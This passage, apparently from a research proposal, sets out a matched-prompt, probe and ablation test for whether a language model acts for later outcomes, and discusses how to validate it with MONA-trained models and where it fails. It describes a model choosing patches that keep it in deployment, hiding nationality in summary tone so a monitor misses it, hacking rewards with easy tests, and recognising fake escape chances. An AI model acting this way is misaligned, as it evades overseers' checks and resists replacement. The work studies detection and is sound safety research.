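1. **Write matched prompts.** Give the model a repair with two equally good patches, X and Y, and have the user say that either is fine. In version 1, the prompt mentions that next month's maintenance will go to the same model if the program uses X and to a competitor's model if it uses Y. In version 2, these consequences are swapped.
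2. **Measure the choice.** Run both versions many times, with many different tasks, and calculate the difference in how often the model chooses X.
3. **Train a probe.** Use activations from before the choice to predict which patch would keep the model in use. Test the probe on tasks and wordings that it has not seen.
4. **Remove the representation.** Edit the activations so that the probe can no longer tell the two versions apart, and run the tasks again.
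5. **Check the work.** Compare the model's choices and the quality of its repairs before and after the edit.

The quantity of interest in the second step is

$$D = P(X \mid \text{version 1}) - P(X \mid \text{version 2})$$

A model with a fixed preference for X will choose it equally often in both versions, so D will be zero. If a model chose X in 55% of 500 runs of version 1 and 45% of 500 runs of version 2, D would be 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six points.

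The model might also treat the mention of the maintenance contract as a hint about what the user wants. Control prompts could mention consequences that should matter to nobody, such as which of two identical servers will store the program. If the model's choices also change with these consequences, it is probably reacting to the mention itself.

Researchers could give the model a belief about the consequence instead of stating it in the prompt. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) train models to hold contrasting beliefs about what their grader rewards, then test whether their behaviour follows those beliefs. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests an alternative that needs no training, in which researchers write a belief into the start of the model's chain of thought and let the model continue. This would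 not work well for reasoning the model does not write out.

For the fourth step, researchers could adapt the edit that Kim and Lee used to switch articles by setting every activation's value along the probe's direction to the average over both versions. The same information may remain in other directions or at other positions, so they should train a new probe on the edited activations. If the new probe succeeds, the edit has not removed the information. For comparison, they should also try random edits of the same size and edits that remove an unrelated fact from the prompt.

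Hidden tests can measure the quality of the repairs. With 1,000 runs before the edit, 1,000 after, and a pass rate of about 90%, researchers could detect a change of roughly three percentage points. They need this check because editing how a model represents the future can easily affect how well it does the task. When Mráz and Shenk steered Qwen3-32B on a travel-planning benchmark, moderate steering towards the long term raised its score for sensible itineraries, while steering towards the short term lowered it.

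The possible results are:

| Choice follows the later outcome | Removal ends the difference | Quality stays the same | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Good evidence that the model acts for the outcome |
| Yes | Yes | No | The edit may have damaged the model or removed something the task needs |
| Yes | No | Yes | The model responds to the outcome, but by a route the edit missed |
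| No | – | – | No sign of the goal in these scenarios |

In the backup example, removing the representation of next month might lead the model to set a two-week expiry date. That would make the work worse, so the result would go in the second row.

The matched prompts alone can show that a model responds to a later consequence. The probe and the intervention show whether that response depends on a representation of the consequence. Researchers could then look for the same representation in ordinary work, where there is no matched prompt for comparison.

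Even a result in the first row has another possible explanation. According to a comment on *Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models*, a model that only predicts text could also seem to steer towards a later result. If the prompt describes a dialogue in which an AI never says anything offensive, such a model would avoid a token that tends to lead to an offensive remark. Similarly, a model might choose the patch that keeps it in use because an AI in a story would do so. Repeating the test in realistic working environments, with the consequence mentioned only among other project notes, would make this explanation less likely.

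### Validating the test on models with known horizons

Before anyone relies on this test, it should give the right answer on models that researchers have deliberately trained to have short or long goal horizons. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a suitable pair of training methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning lets a later reward reinforce earlier steps, whereas MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each step on its own:

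$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

The first term is the immediate reward for the step. The second is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what happens. The model can therefore learn to take steps whose benefits come later, but only if the overseer expects those benefits. This could make MONA models especially useful for validation, because they may look far ahead without any incentive to act for later rewards.

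Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments:

- **Writing tests and code:** a language model writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code that has to pass them. Ordinary training produced correct but very simple tests, which made the second step easy. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a better set that it had not seen.
- **Loan applications:** a language model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the rewritten text alone. In this artificial data, nationality predicts the right decision perfectly. The ordinarily trained model hid clues to nationality in the tone of its summaries, while the MONA model did not.
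- **A camera in a grid:** an agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the game. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed from the released data that the ordinarily trained agent exploited the camera 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did.

The programming environment is probably the best place to start. Researchers could treat writing the tests as the whole task, which makes the later coding score a post-task outcome. One version of the prompt would say that the model will write the code itself. The other would say that a different system will write it and that the result will not affect the model's score. If the ordinarily trained model writes easy tests only in the first version, it is acting for its later score. If it writes easy tests in both, it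 has only learned a habit, and researchers should not label it as long-horizon. The MONA model should write equally thorough tests in both versions.

The camera environment is less useful for this purpose because the agent in the main experiment was a table of scores, which has no activations to probe. Farquhar and colleagues also trained a small neural network, however. The environment does show how researchers could train a series of models with different horizons. MONA can reward each step only for results up to M steps later, and a larger M made the camera-blocking strategy more common. If the test works, its score should also rise with M.

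However, the training method doesn't guarantee the model's horizon. Farquhar and colleagues note that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking, but a model could still hack rewards this way for other reasons. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) found that some supposedly myopic learners act for later rounds. In Carlsmith's simplified version of their game, an agent can take one point for itself each day or give ten points to the next day's agent. A myopic agent should always take the point, but one learning method that ignores future rewards sometimes settled on giving about 90% of the time. This method scores each action by the average reward that has followed it. An agent that often gives has usually just received ten points from the previous day's agent, and those points raise the score for giving.

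The overseer's approval can also bring back a long horizon. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, and the model being trained again learned to hide nationality in its summaries. Researchers should therefore confirm each model's behaviour with matched prompts before using that model to validate the probe and the intervention.

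Both methods also deal only with rewards inside an episode. To validate a test for beyond-episode goals, researchers would have to train such goals into some models deliberately. Carlsmith suggests training models on episodes of different lengths and seeing how far ahead their goals extend, before the models know enough about their training to conceal anything. The final validation should use goals and training methods that the test's designers did not know about, because otherwise a probe could learn to recognise signs of a particular training run.

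### How the test could miss a distant goal

A model might pursue a distant goal only in rare conditions. If those conditions occur in one of every 10,000 episodes, a random sample of 1,000 will miss them about 90% of the time. Testers can try to create the conditions deliberately, but the most important ones are the hardest to create. Carlsmith explains that developers cannot safely give a model a real opportunity to escape or seize control, and a capable model may recognise a fake one. He also suggests honest tests, such as giving the model a secure, well-resourced environment where it would gain more by openly pursuing its goals than by waiting.

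A habit can also promote a distant outcome that the model doesn't represent. For example, a chatbot rewarded whenever users return the next day might learn to end every conversation with a question, even when told that the user will never come back. It would behave the same way on both matched prompts, which is the correct result under the definition used here. But the habit would still affect users as it would if the chatbot were aiming for their return, and an overseer would have to find it by examining what training rewarded.

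The test could also fail by looking for the wrong later outcome. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes AIs that want a high reward on the current episode, AIs that want reinforcement for each separate action, and AIs that want developers to deploy them, regardless of the reward they get. A probe for future reward might miss the third kind, so testers need matched prompts for several kinds of later outcome.

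Training can also make a model's goals harder to detect. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe finds a distant goal, the model may lose the goal, or it may start to represent the goal in a way the probe misses. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

Their loan experiment shows that a model can use hidden information without a monitor detecting it. The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor for nationality. But its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications and kept the correct answers the same. This comparison of matched inputs showed that the model was still using nationality.

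The experiment does not show that the monitor caused the model to hide nationality, because the model also hid it in a run where the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentioning it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. Developers still have good reason to keep the probe out of training and to reserve a second one only for checking.

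### How many alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose that later outcomes drive the model's actions in 10 of 1,000 episodes. A detector with 90% sensitivity catches 9 of them. If it also gives a false alarm on 5% of the other 990, it flags about 50 more. The proportion of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 10}{0.9 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 990} = \frac{9}{58.5} \approx 15\%$$

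To make half the alarms correct, the designers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.9%.

Running the matched-prompt test on every flagged episode could remove many of the false alarms. If that test had the same error rates as the detector, and the two made unrelated mistakes, about 8 real cases and 2 or 3 false ones would remain. But their mistakes may be related, because an episode involving a will or a backup could cause both to err for the same reason.

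The total number of alarms is weak evidence of whether the model has such a goal. A model that never acted for later outcomes would produce about 50 alarms in 1,000 episodes, and chance alone could easily raise this to 59. Over 10,000 episodes, the expected totals would be 500 without the goal and 585 with it, a gap too large to attribute to chance. But a model without the goal would also produce about 585 alarms if the detector's true false-alarm rate were 5.85% instead of 5%. Researchers would have to know that rate very accurately for the same mix of tasks, since a week with more tasks involving wills and backups could raise it.

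Nobody knows how common the behaviour is. Carlsmith gives a 25% chance that a somewhat better-than-human model, trained on long real-world tasks with standard methods, would perform well in training in substantial part to gain power later. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* considers AIs that seek reward for its own sake, and gives a 45% chance that their interest would extend beyond the current episode. These are personal estimates of which goals a model will have. The calculation depends on how many episodes such a goal would change the model's behaviour in, which neither figure measures.
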